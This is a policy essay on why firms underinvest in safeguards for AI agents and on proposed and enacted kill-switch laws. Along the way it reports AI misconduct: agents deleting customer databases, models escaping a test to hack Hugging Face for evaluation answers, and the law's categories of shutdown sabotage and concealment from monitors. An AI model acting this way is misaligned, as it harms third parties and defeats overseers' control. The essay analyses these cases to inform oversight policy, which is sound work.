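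The trap is hard to notice because output rises before it falls. Suppose each engineer spends 36 hours a week on output and four on upkeep. Dropping the upkeep raises output by 11% in the first week. If capability then falls by 2% a week, weekly output stays above its old level for six weeks, and cumulative output stays ahead for 11. A manager who checks the results after a month would conclude that the upkeep was a waste of time.

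Managers may also draw the wrong lesson about their staff. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours, overestimates the extra effort threefold, and concludes that pressure works. Later, the firm promotes people who rescue troubled projects, who then tend to promote others like themselves.

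Experience is an even less reliable guide to the value of safeguards against rare accidents. Suppose that dropping a safeguard raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%. A manager who drops it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90% for a manager who keeps it, so most managers who drop it will seem to have been right for as long as they hold the job.

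If this explanation is correct, we would expect companies to tighten their safeguards after accidents, let them weaken in quiet periods, and put off some cheap fixes until something breaks. Replit, Railway and OpenAI's new monitoring all fit the prediction about cheap fixes. But an accident also gives a company new information about the risk, so a rational firm would tighten its safeguards too. A better test is whether companies maintain their safeguards in quiet periods, for example by continuing to test their kill switches in a year without incidents. Nobody has published data on that.

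The theory also predicts that safeguards suffer when a company has less slack, and the four biggest spenders have much less than they did. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. They can still easily afford monitors and sandboxes. Their engineers' time is probably scarcer than money, and cash-flow figures don't measure that.

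### Competition punishes delay

A company that spends time on safeguards may fall behind one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, with teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

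Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

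*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and it falls when capability matters more than cutting corners (a larger μ).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
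|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, in this model of the race, the danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak risks taking fewer precautions, and so does a leader that sees a close rival. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing how capable unreleased AI systems are. It isn't a reason to avoid publishing how much compute goes to monitoring, because teams in the model have no way to reassure each other about safety.

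Precautions do slow developers down in practice. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead uses compute that could have gone into building better models. But the race model fits everyday accidents badly, because it assumes one finish line and a disaster that hurts every team equally. If one company's agents delete a customer's database, the customer leaves and a rival gains, so competition can also give companies a reason to be careful.

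*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the idea to companies that choose how much compute to use to make their models more capable. In its model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would lengthen it to 69 months. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only partially.

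These numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into such research, then worked out how strongly they must care about winning for that to make sense. The model therefore can't show that real labs care that much. It is more useful for comparing larger safety budgets with slowing down. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while coordinated slowing lowers it to about 4%. If that is even roughly right, speed influences risk more than safety's share of compute does, and a debate about that share alone leaves it out.

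A little behavioural evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company's board, but the result matches the model, in which weaker teams take bigger risks.

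If competition is the main reason safeguards lag, we would expect companies to relax their safeguards when rivals do, companies that are behind to be the least careful, and pledges to pause to depend on what competitors do. Several developers have made their pledges conditional in this way. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety, though they have an interest in saying so because it excuses them.

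The best evidence against a pure race is OpenAI's behaviour in August. Besides pausing some training for two weeks, it put its largest planned training run on hold, even though Anthropic, its closest rival, said it saw no need to slow down. A company in a pure race wouldn't have done that. But OpenAI acted only after a public breach and an alarming test result, so competition may still explain why it didn't act sooner.

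### Other people bear part of the loss

A safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost the company $200 million and society $1 billion in total. The company's expected saving is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Society's expected saving is $10 million, twice the safeguard's cost.

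The company would buy the safeguard if it had to bear at least $500 million of the loss, or if the safeguard cost less than $2 million. So this problem affects only safeguards that cost between $2 million and $10 million, and it can't explain why companies neglect very cheap ones. Legal liability won't always fix the problem, because a firm worth $200 million can't pay out $1 billion.

In Gan's race, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates for all of them. Ignoring harm to the other labs explains 35% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 56% when it is 25%. The contest to win explains the rest. The split depends on which cause Gan removes first, so these percentages are averages over both orders. They leave out losses to the public, so they understate how much of the harm falls on others.

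This cause predicts that companies protect themselves first. They should have good spending caps and backups of their own data, and weaker protection for customers and bystanders. The public cases are mixed:

- Railway's missing undo hurt PocketOS and people collecting rental cars far more than it hurt Railway, as the theory predicts.
- When Waymo's cars stalled, San Francisco's emergency staff bore some of the cost of an overloaded hotline, which also fits.
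- Knight Capital's own money was at stake, so losses to other people can't explain its missing control.

Knight's failure looks much more like the capability trap, or plain oversight, than like a calculation that the damage would fall on others.

### Users dislike delay and interruptions

Safeguards can also fall behind because the people they protect don't want them. If 7.2% of actions needed approval, the rate at OpenAI without its automatic reviewer, someone supervising four of the example company's agents would get about 17 requests an hour, which would make it hard to do any other work.

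Even automated checks take time. If a monitor adds two seconds to each action, a job of 1,000 actions takes 33 minutes longer. That hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but a programmer waiting for the result may well choose a rival tool without the monitor.

Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that companies will invest in safeguards users don't notice, such as sandboxes and automatic reviewers, and that users will switch off the rest. The records of coding agents fit this prediction very well. Many Claude Code users turned permission checks off, and Anthropic responded by building an automatic reviewer. OpenAI absorbs the cost of its new monitoring, so customers have less reason to object to it.

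Spending figures would not show whether staff bypass a safeguard. A company might spend $10 million on an excellent approval system that half its staff have set to approve everything. Spending more would help only if it made the system less annoying to use.

### The case that investment is adequate

Most companies have strong reasons of their own to contain their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, as reported by Anhaia, 43% of organisations had suffered operational disruption from an agent incident in the past year, and 35% had lost money. Outages also drive away customers. Knight lost far more from its failure than from the fine that followed, so a trading firm would have a financial reason to want a working circuit breaker even without a regulator.

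Many controls are also cheap. A spending cap takes minutes to set, and Railway's repair took a week. If a company can get most of the protection it needs for very little money, its spending could be low even when its protection is adequate.

Containment is also easier to budget for than other safety work. The newsletter scenarica contrasts it with alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right goals. A company can hire people to build a monitor, budget for it, give it a version number and have an outsider test it, but it can't schedule the delivery of correct goals. On this view, containment should be the last kind of safety work that companies neglect, because managers know how to buy it. The newsletter expects companies and insurers to settle on containment as the standard without proof that it works, a worry that is almost the opposite of underinvestment.

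A small share can also be the right share. Suppose the first $1 million spent on containment cuts a company's expected yearly losses from $20 million to $4 million, and a second million would cut them only to $3.5 million. The company should stop after the first million, whether that is 10% of its AI budget or 0.1%. If it doubles its spending on chips, the share halves, but the company may be just as safe. The right amount depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, which none of the published percentages measure.

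Security chiefs expect AI to keep pushing up their spending for another one to two years before budgets return to normal, according to a March 2026 survey of 302 chiefs by the consulting firm BCG. They don't say how much of the increase will go to containing agents.

This argument is strong for ordinary accidents at companies that bear their own losses. I expect a bank to protect its payment systems from its own agents reasonably well, since it has protected them from its own staff for decades. But the argument has two weak points.

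A cheap control doesn't help if the company doesn't use it. Replit and Railway made their inexpensive repairs only after a failure. These cases show that self-interest wasn't enough to get cheap work done beforehand, though they don't show that budgets were too small.

Second, self-interest does least to prevent the largest accidents, because most of the loss falls on other people. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student thesis, summarises a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a society facing an extinction risk of about 1% should spend around 2% of its national income on reducing it. For the United States, that is roughly $600 billion a year, close to what the four companies are spending on capital projects. Jones's figure depends on the size of the risk and on how much safety the money can buy, and both are very uncertain. But no published proxy for safety spending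 is close to that amount, so anyone who accepts the 1% estimate will find it hard to call current spending adequate.

### Underinvestment or technical difficulty

A safeguard may be weak because nobody funded a better one or because nobody knows how to build one. More money fixes a lack of funding quickly, but a lack of knowledge slowly or never. The clearest way to tell which was the cause is to check whether a remedy existed before the failure and how long the repair took.

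| Weakness | Remedy available beforehand | Repair | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent could reach live data | Yes, separate databases | Days | Underinvestment |
| Railway's software interface had no undo | Yes, its own dashboard had one | A week | Underinvestment |
| Knight's risk monitor couldn't stop orders | Yes, an automatic limit | Too late for the firm | Underinvestment |
| Developers' frameworks lack audits and risk officers | Yes, in other industries | Still missing at most | Underinvestment |
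| Developers' frameworks set poor risk thresholds | No, even the best parts combined score 28% | Unknown | Difficulty |
| Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes | Only in part | Months, then a repeat | Difficulty |

Hindsight makes the first three rows look worse than they were. Before a failure, a company has many possible gaps and doesn't know which one will matter. If there are 200 and each takes an engineer a week to close, closing them all would take one engineer about four years. Railway's one-week repair was one of many it could have made. Even so, four years of an engineer's time might cost about $1 million, which is not much for a company that holds other firms' live databases.

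Internal records would be better evidence than these cases. A rejected request for more monitoring staff would point clearly to underinvestment if it included an estimate of what the staff would have prevented. A list of known gaps that stayed the same from one quarter to the next while the number of agents doubled would also point clearly to underinvestment. If a company had approved every request and its monitors still missed a third of planted attacks, the problem would be technical.

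A developer could also double the compute for its monitor and measure how many more harmful actions it catches. A rise in the catch rate from 80% to 95% would suggest that the old budget was too small, but if the rate rose only to 81%, more spending on the same monitor would be a waste. Theoretical models can't settle this, because they have to assume the answer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), for instance, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Those gains follow from assumptions about how fast safety research produces results.

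Comparing companies would help separate the causes of underinvestment. Suppose two firms use the same agents, but only one pays for its customers' losses. If that firm has better safeguards, then bearing losses affects how much firms invest in them. If both are equally careless until their first accident, the capability trap is the better explanation. Rules that shift losses onto companies create natural tests of this, provided somebody records the companies' safeguards before and after the rules take effect.

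Over several years the two explanations become harder to separate, because technical limits depend partly on earlier research budgets. Repenning and Sterman found that improving a simple process took a few months, while improving a complex one such as product development could take several years. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are already becoming less dependable, and finding a replacement is likely to be slow. A company that cuts research on a replacement in 2026 may be unable to get a good monitor in 2029, however much it spends.

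## What laws and official guidance require

A company has little reason to pay for a safeguard that mainly protects other people, unless a law requires it or makes the company pay for the harm. As of early December 2026, few laws do either for AI agents. No US federal law requires AI developers to be able to shut down their models. California requires incident reports but no kill switch, and the European Union has postponed its rule on stop buttons. Several US bills would go further, but none has become law.

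### Rules in force

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

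Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The deadlines cover only reporting. Agents as busy as the example company's 1,000 would take about 1.4 million actions in 24 hours and 21.6 million in 15 days.

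SB 53 doesn't require a kill switch, but the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that promises to halt a dangerous model within an hour could be fined if it takes two, while a company that promises "appropriate" measures faces much less risk of a fine. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, which many already were. The law also doesn't require independent audits to check compliance. Legislators dropped them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

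The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

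"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so an agent that cleans up a shop's order database would normally fall outside Article 14. Overseers are also supposed to stay aware of automation bias, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. That is a large omission, given that 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

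Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems.

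The EU has one power that resembles a kill switch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. As a market regulator's tool, this power suits cases where weeks of investigation show that a model is dangerous. It would be far too slow to stop an agent that is deleting records, and it applies only to the European market.

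The US government has also stopped AI models without a kill-switch law. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office calls this awkward, understandably, because export law governs who may receive a technology, not whether it behaves safely. Still, the episode shows that officials determined to stop a model may be able to use existing law to do it.

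Lawsuits can shift losses onto companies without any new rule. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If the state wins, developers will have to bear more of the cost of harm to outsiders, but the outcome won't be known for years.

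### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents as few permissions as possible, monitor them, and keep people in charge of high-impact actions. The agencies also say that, until security methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

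This is good advice for the company with the database agent, and it deals with ordinary accidents that most AI legislation ignores. It recommends measures like Replit's separate databases and Railway's 48-hour undo. But a company can ignore it without penalty. Its main legal effect may come if a court has to decide whether a company that lost a customer's data had taken reasonable care.

Federal policy also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to take part in testing their models' hacking abilities and to provide access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to an article on the website of the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Testing before release may identify a dangerous model but cannot stop one that is already running.

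### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency.

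A company would have to meet three conditions for the Act to apply:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers that technology to others, for example through an API or a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

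The Act exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. It wouldn't cover the company with 1,000 agents, which uses the technology without selling it, but it probably would cover the supplier of that company's model. It could also cover a software firm that didn't build a model but earned enough from a product based on one. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget said the bill's narrow reach should ease fears that it will affect everyday users of AI. The Secretary would update the definitions every year.

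Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stop running the model to produce output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The third ability matters most for the example company because, if somebody hijacked its agents, the supplier could cut off that one account without affecting other customers. None of the four abilities would cancel a deletion already under way in the company's own database, so the company has to handle that itself.

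When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a graduated scheme for responding to credible evidence of risk. The mildest step is throttling, which could mean running the model more slowly, limiting who can use it or giving it less computing power. Beyond that, the company could disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move work to a backup system or roll back to an earlier version of the model.

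The Act does not require testing of the switch or set a maximum stopping delay. The Secretary must issue binding rules within 90 days, which could add both requirements, and voluntary standards on how to shut a system down within 180 days. Companies could therefore have to comply for three months before seeing the official advice on how to do so. California's rules for driverless cars are much more concrete, since they set time limits for answering emergency workers and clearing an area.

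If the Secretary decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, he or she could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government must verify compliance and report to Congress.

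A company that objects to an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that took the full 48 hours might therefore wait seven days from the order for a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

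Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so ignoring an emergency order could cost it about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. That company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to turn off its main product, though it would also risk a court order.

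### When a test reaches outside systems

The Act recognises four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

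The Act allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, though some of its supporters describe a power to act on a credible risk. Three of the four kinds of incident do not require actual harm, so an order could still come before a disaster.

The fourth kind is also very broad. An agent that goes against its instructions in a "high-stakes context" can count, and read broadly, that includes the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. A company must report each incident within 15 days of learning about it. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the example company's agents alone would produce 14 harmful actions a day, and a large developer has many such customers. Unless the rules narrow the definition, the government could receive so many reports about small accidents that it overlooks a serious one.

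The Act might not cover the incident that prompted it. An event counts under the Act only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test in July when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Semafor reports that the models were trying to get the answers to an evaluation of their hacking skills. Lieu's office says the bill addresses this incident.

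The Act's exclusion for structured tests can be read in two ways. It could cover the whole episode because the episode began as part of a structured test, so the Act wouldn't apply. Or it could depend on where the harm occurred, in which case the exclusion ended when the models left the test environment, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test.

The definition of red-teaming supports the second reading because it requires a controlled environment, and it is hard to call an environment controlled once the models have escaped it. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would point to those words. They might also argue that the models pursued the goal they had been given, a good score, and that only the method was unintended.

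The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately try to make models sabotage shutdowns and hide things from monitors, and a law that treated every success as an emergency would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. Congress could keep that protection but end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment without the owner's consent. SB 53 has a narrower exemption for one of its own categories, models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. It covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

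California's recommendations, published in November, cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A federal law that exempted all such incidents would leave out the best-known kind of AI emergency so far.

### Other bills in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues list two other kill-switch bills besides Lieu's: a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill by Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey. All three would require a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it does, but they differ on whether officials could order either step.

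Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the developer, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

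Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Paul's question is a fair criticism of a mandate with no size limit, but a much weaker one of Lieu's bill, which would apply to the large supplier behind the doctor's software, not to the doctor. Because one objection was enough to prevent a vote, we can't infer from this how many senators support the idea.

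The Senate had no timetable for votes on John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes two more proposals that appeared in November. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, give independent reviewers access inside AI companies, and expand incident reporting.

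The FRONTIER Act would also add civil penalties for near misses, which could discourage companies from looking for them. Near misses are among the best sources of information about weak safeguards. Penalising only the failure to report them would avoid this problem.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

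### California returns to the kill switch

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols but objected to a solution that wasn't based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their abilities (veto message, quoted in California Assembly, 2025). SB 53 followed a year later without the shutdown requirement.

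On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order directs state agencies and doesn't itself require any company to build a shutoff switch. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), four outside experts would advise on proposals including an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent reviewers working inside AI companies.

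The order also speeds up two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

California published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

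According to Lost Coast Outpost, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models.

A demonstration is better than a written promise, but the state would have to decide how often to require one. If the switch developed two hidden faults a year on average and were tested only by a yearly demonstration, it would be out of order 57% of the time.

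A staff member at METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

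| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Introduced in July, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company only | When the company decides | Blocked in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline published in November |
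| California's recommendations | The state | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | No bill yet |

### Objections to state-ordered shutdown

Shutting down an AI model could do more damage than the incident it ends. If a hospital's records system, a bank's fraud checks and a port's scheduling all depend on one model, an order to turn it off would disrupt all three, even if only one customer's agents were at fault. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity.

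Under Lieu's bill, the government can begin by throttling a model, suspending one account, or moving users to an earlier version, and the Secretary must consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. But a fallback only works if someone has prepared it. A hospital that has tuned its software to one version of a model may find that the older version makes different mistakes. TechTarget's interview reports that some companies are already adding kill-switch clauses to their contracts with AI vendors. A sensible contract would also cover what happens when someone else shuts off the model.

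A Secretary could also abuse the power by using a doubtful incident to punish a company that had criticised the administration, or to help a rival. Requiring consultation with two other officials is a weak protection, because the president appoints all three. The report to Congress and the right to go to court are stronger protections, but they come after the shutdown.

Three features of the bill make abuse easier than necessary. Emergency orders have no expiry date. The first appeal goes to the person who issued the order. And companies must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as likely to break a service's terms of use, which is a very low bar. An order that lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it would keep most of the power's value in an emergency and remove much of the danger.

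Leaving the switch with the company, as Kennedy proposes, avoids this problem, but the company may hesitate to use it because it loses revenue from the moment it stops. Knight Capital's technicians kept looking for their fault while the losses mounted. California's design is a reasonable compromise because the state would step in only after a company had refused to act, though officials would have to know that the company had refused and was not just slow.

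The British government has declined to create a national kill switch for AI. Such a switch is less useful to a country that hosts few of the leading models. British officials could block access from Britain, but a system in an American data centre would keep running, so they would cut off their own hospitals and companies without stopping it. A country can still require the companies that sell AI there to have working switches, and agree in advance with the country that hosts the models on how to request a shutdown.

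Some models have no owner who can turn them off, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run a copy, and ordering the developer to shut the model down does not stop those copies. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consider the release of weights when defining which companies and technologies it covers, but the developer still could not recall files that thousands of people had already downloaded.

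A law that covers only hosted models is still useful, because the most capable systems generally run on their developers' or cloud providers' computers. It will become less useful if models with public weights catch up. Shutting down a system would then mean acting on chips, data centres or networks, which is less precise. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a report for the research institute RAND, considers three extreme options, which are using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI systems after the rogue one. None looks dependable, and the first two would do enormous harm.

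It is also unclear how well an off switch would work on a system that resists being turned off, which is a reason to require realistic tests. A switch is still worth having because most failures so far have involved systems that would have stopped if someone had given the command in time.

### Who would notice, and who would act

Officials can use these powers only if they learn about the emergency. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues divide the response into detecting the incident, escalating it to decision-makers, and containing it. They argue that governments and developers need to agree beforehand on definitions, warning thresholds and channels of communication.

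The developer will usually have the first warning, because it has the logs. Lieu's bill would allow it 15 days to tell the government. Suppose it calls after two hours instead. The Secretary's staff then spend three hours working out what has happened, two hours consulting the other departments and an hour drafting the order, and the company takes another hour to carry it out. The whole process takes nine hours, which is very fast for a government, but agents taking 60,000 actions an hour would take 540,000 in that time.

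A state-ordered shutdown therefore can't help with a database that disappears in nine seconds, or even with a failure like Knight Capital's. It suits emergencies that last for days, such as a developer refusing to withdraw a dangerous model, or agents that keep attacking outside systems while companies argue about responsibility. For faster failures, the useful part of these laws is the duty to build and test a shutdown switch, which the company can use without waiting for anyone.

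The official who receives the call also needs to know what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" set no measurable threshold, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret the words under pressure. It suggests that companies write down observable triggers in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment.

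Regulators could do the same, for example by requiring a call to the government within an hour whenever an AI system gains access to another organisation's computers without permission. This rule would miss some emergencies and cause a few false alarms. But a duty officer could apply it at three in the morning, and it would have applied in July whether or not the models were taking a test.

Someone also has to be on duty to respond to incidents. Lieu's bill names the officials who would make the decision but doesn't set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and DW notes that even if the Act passes, it will still depend on private companies to cooperate. Until a government has its own technical staff who can read a developer's logs, it will mostly have to rely on the company's account of what its system is doing, including whether it has stopped.
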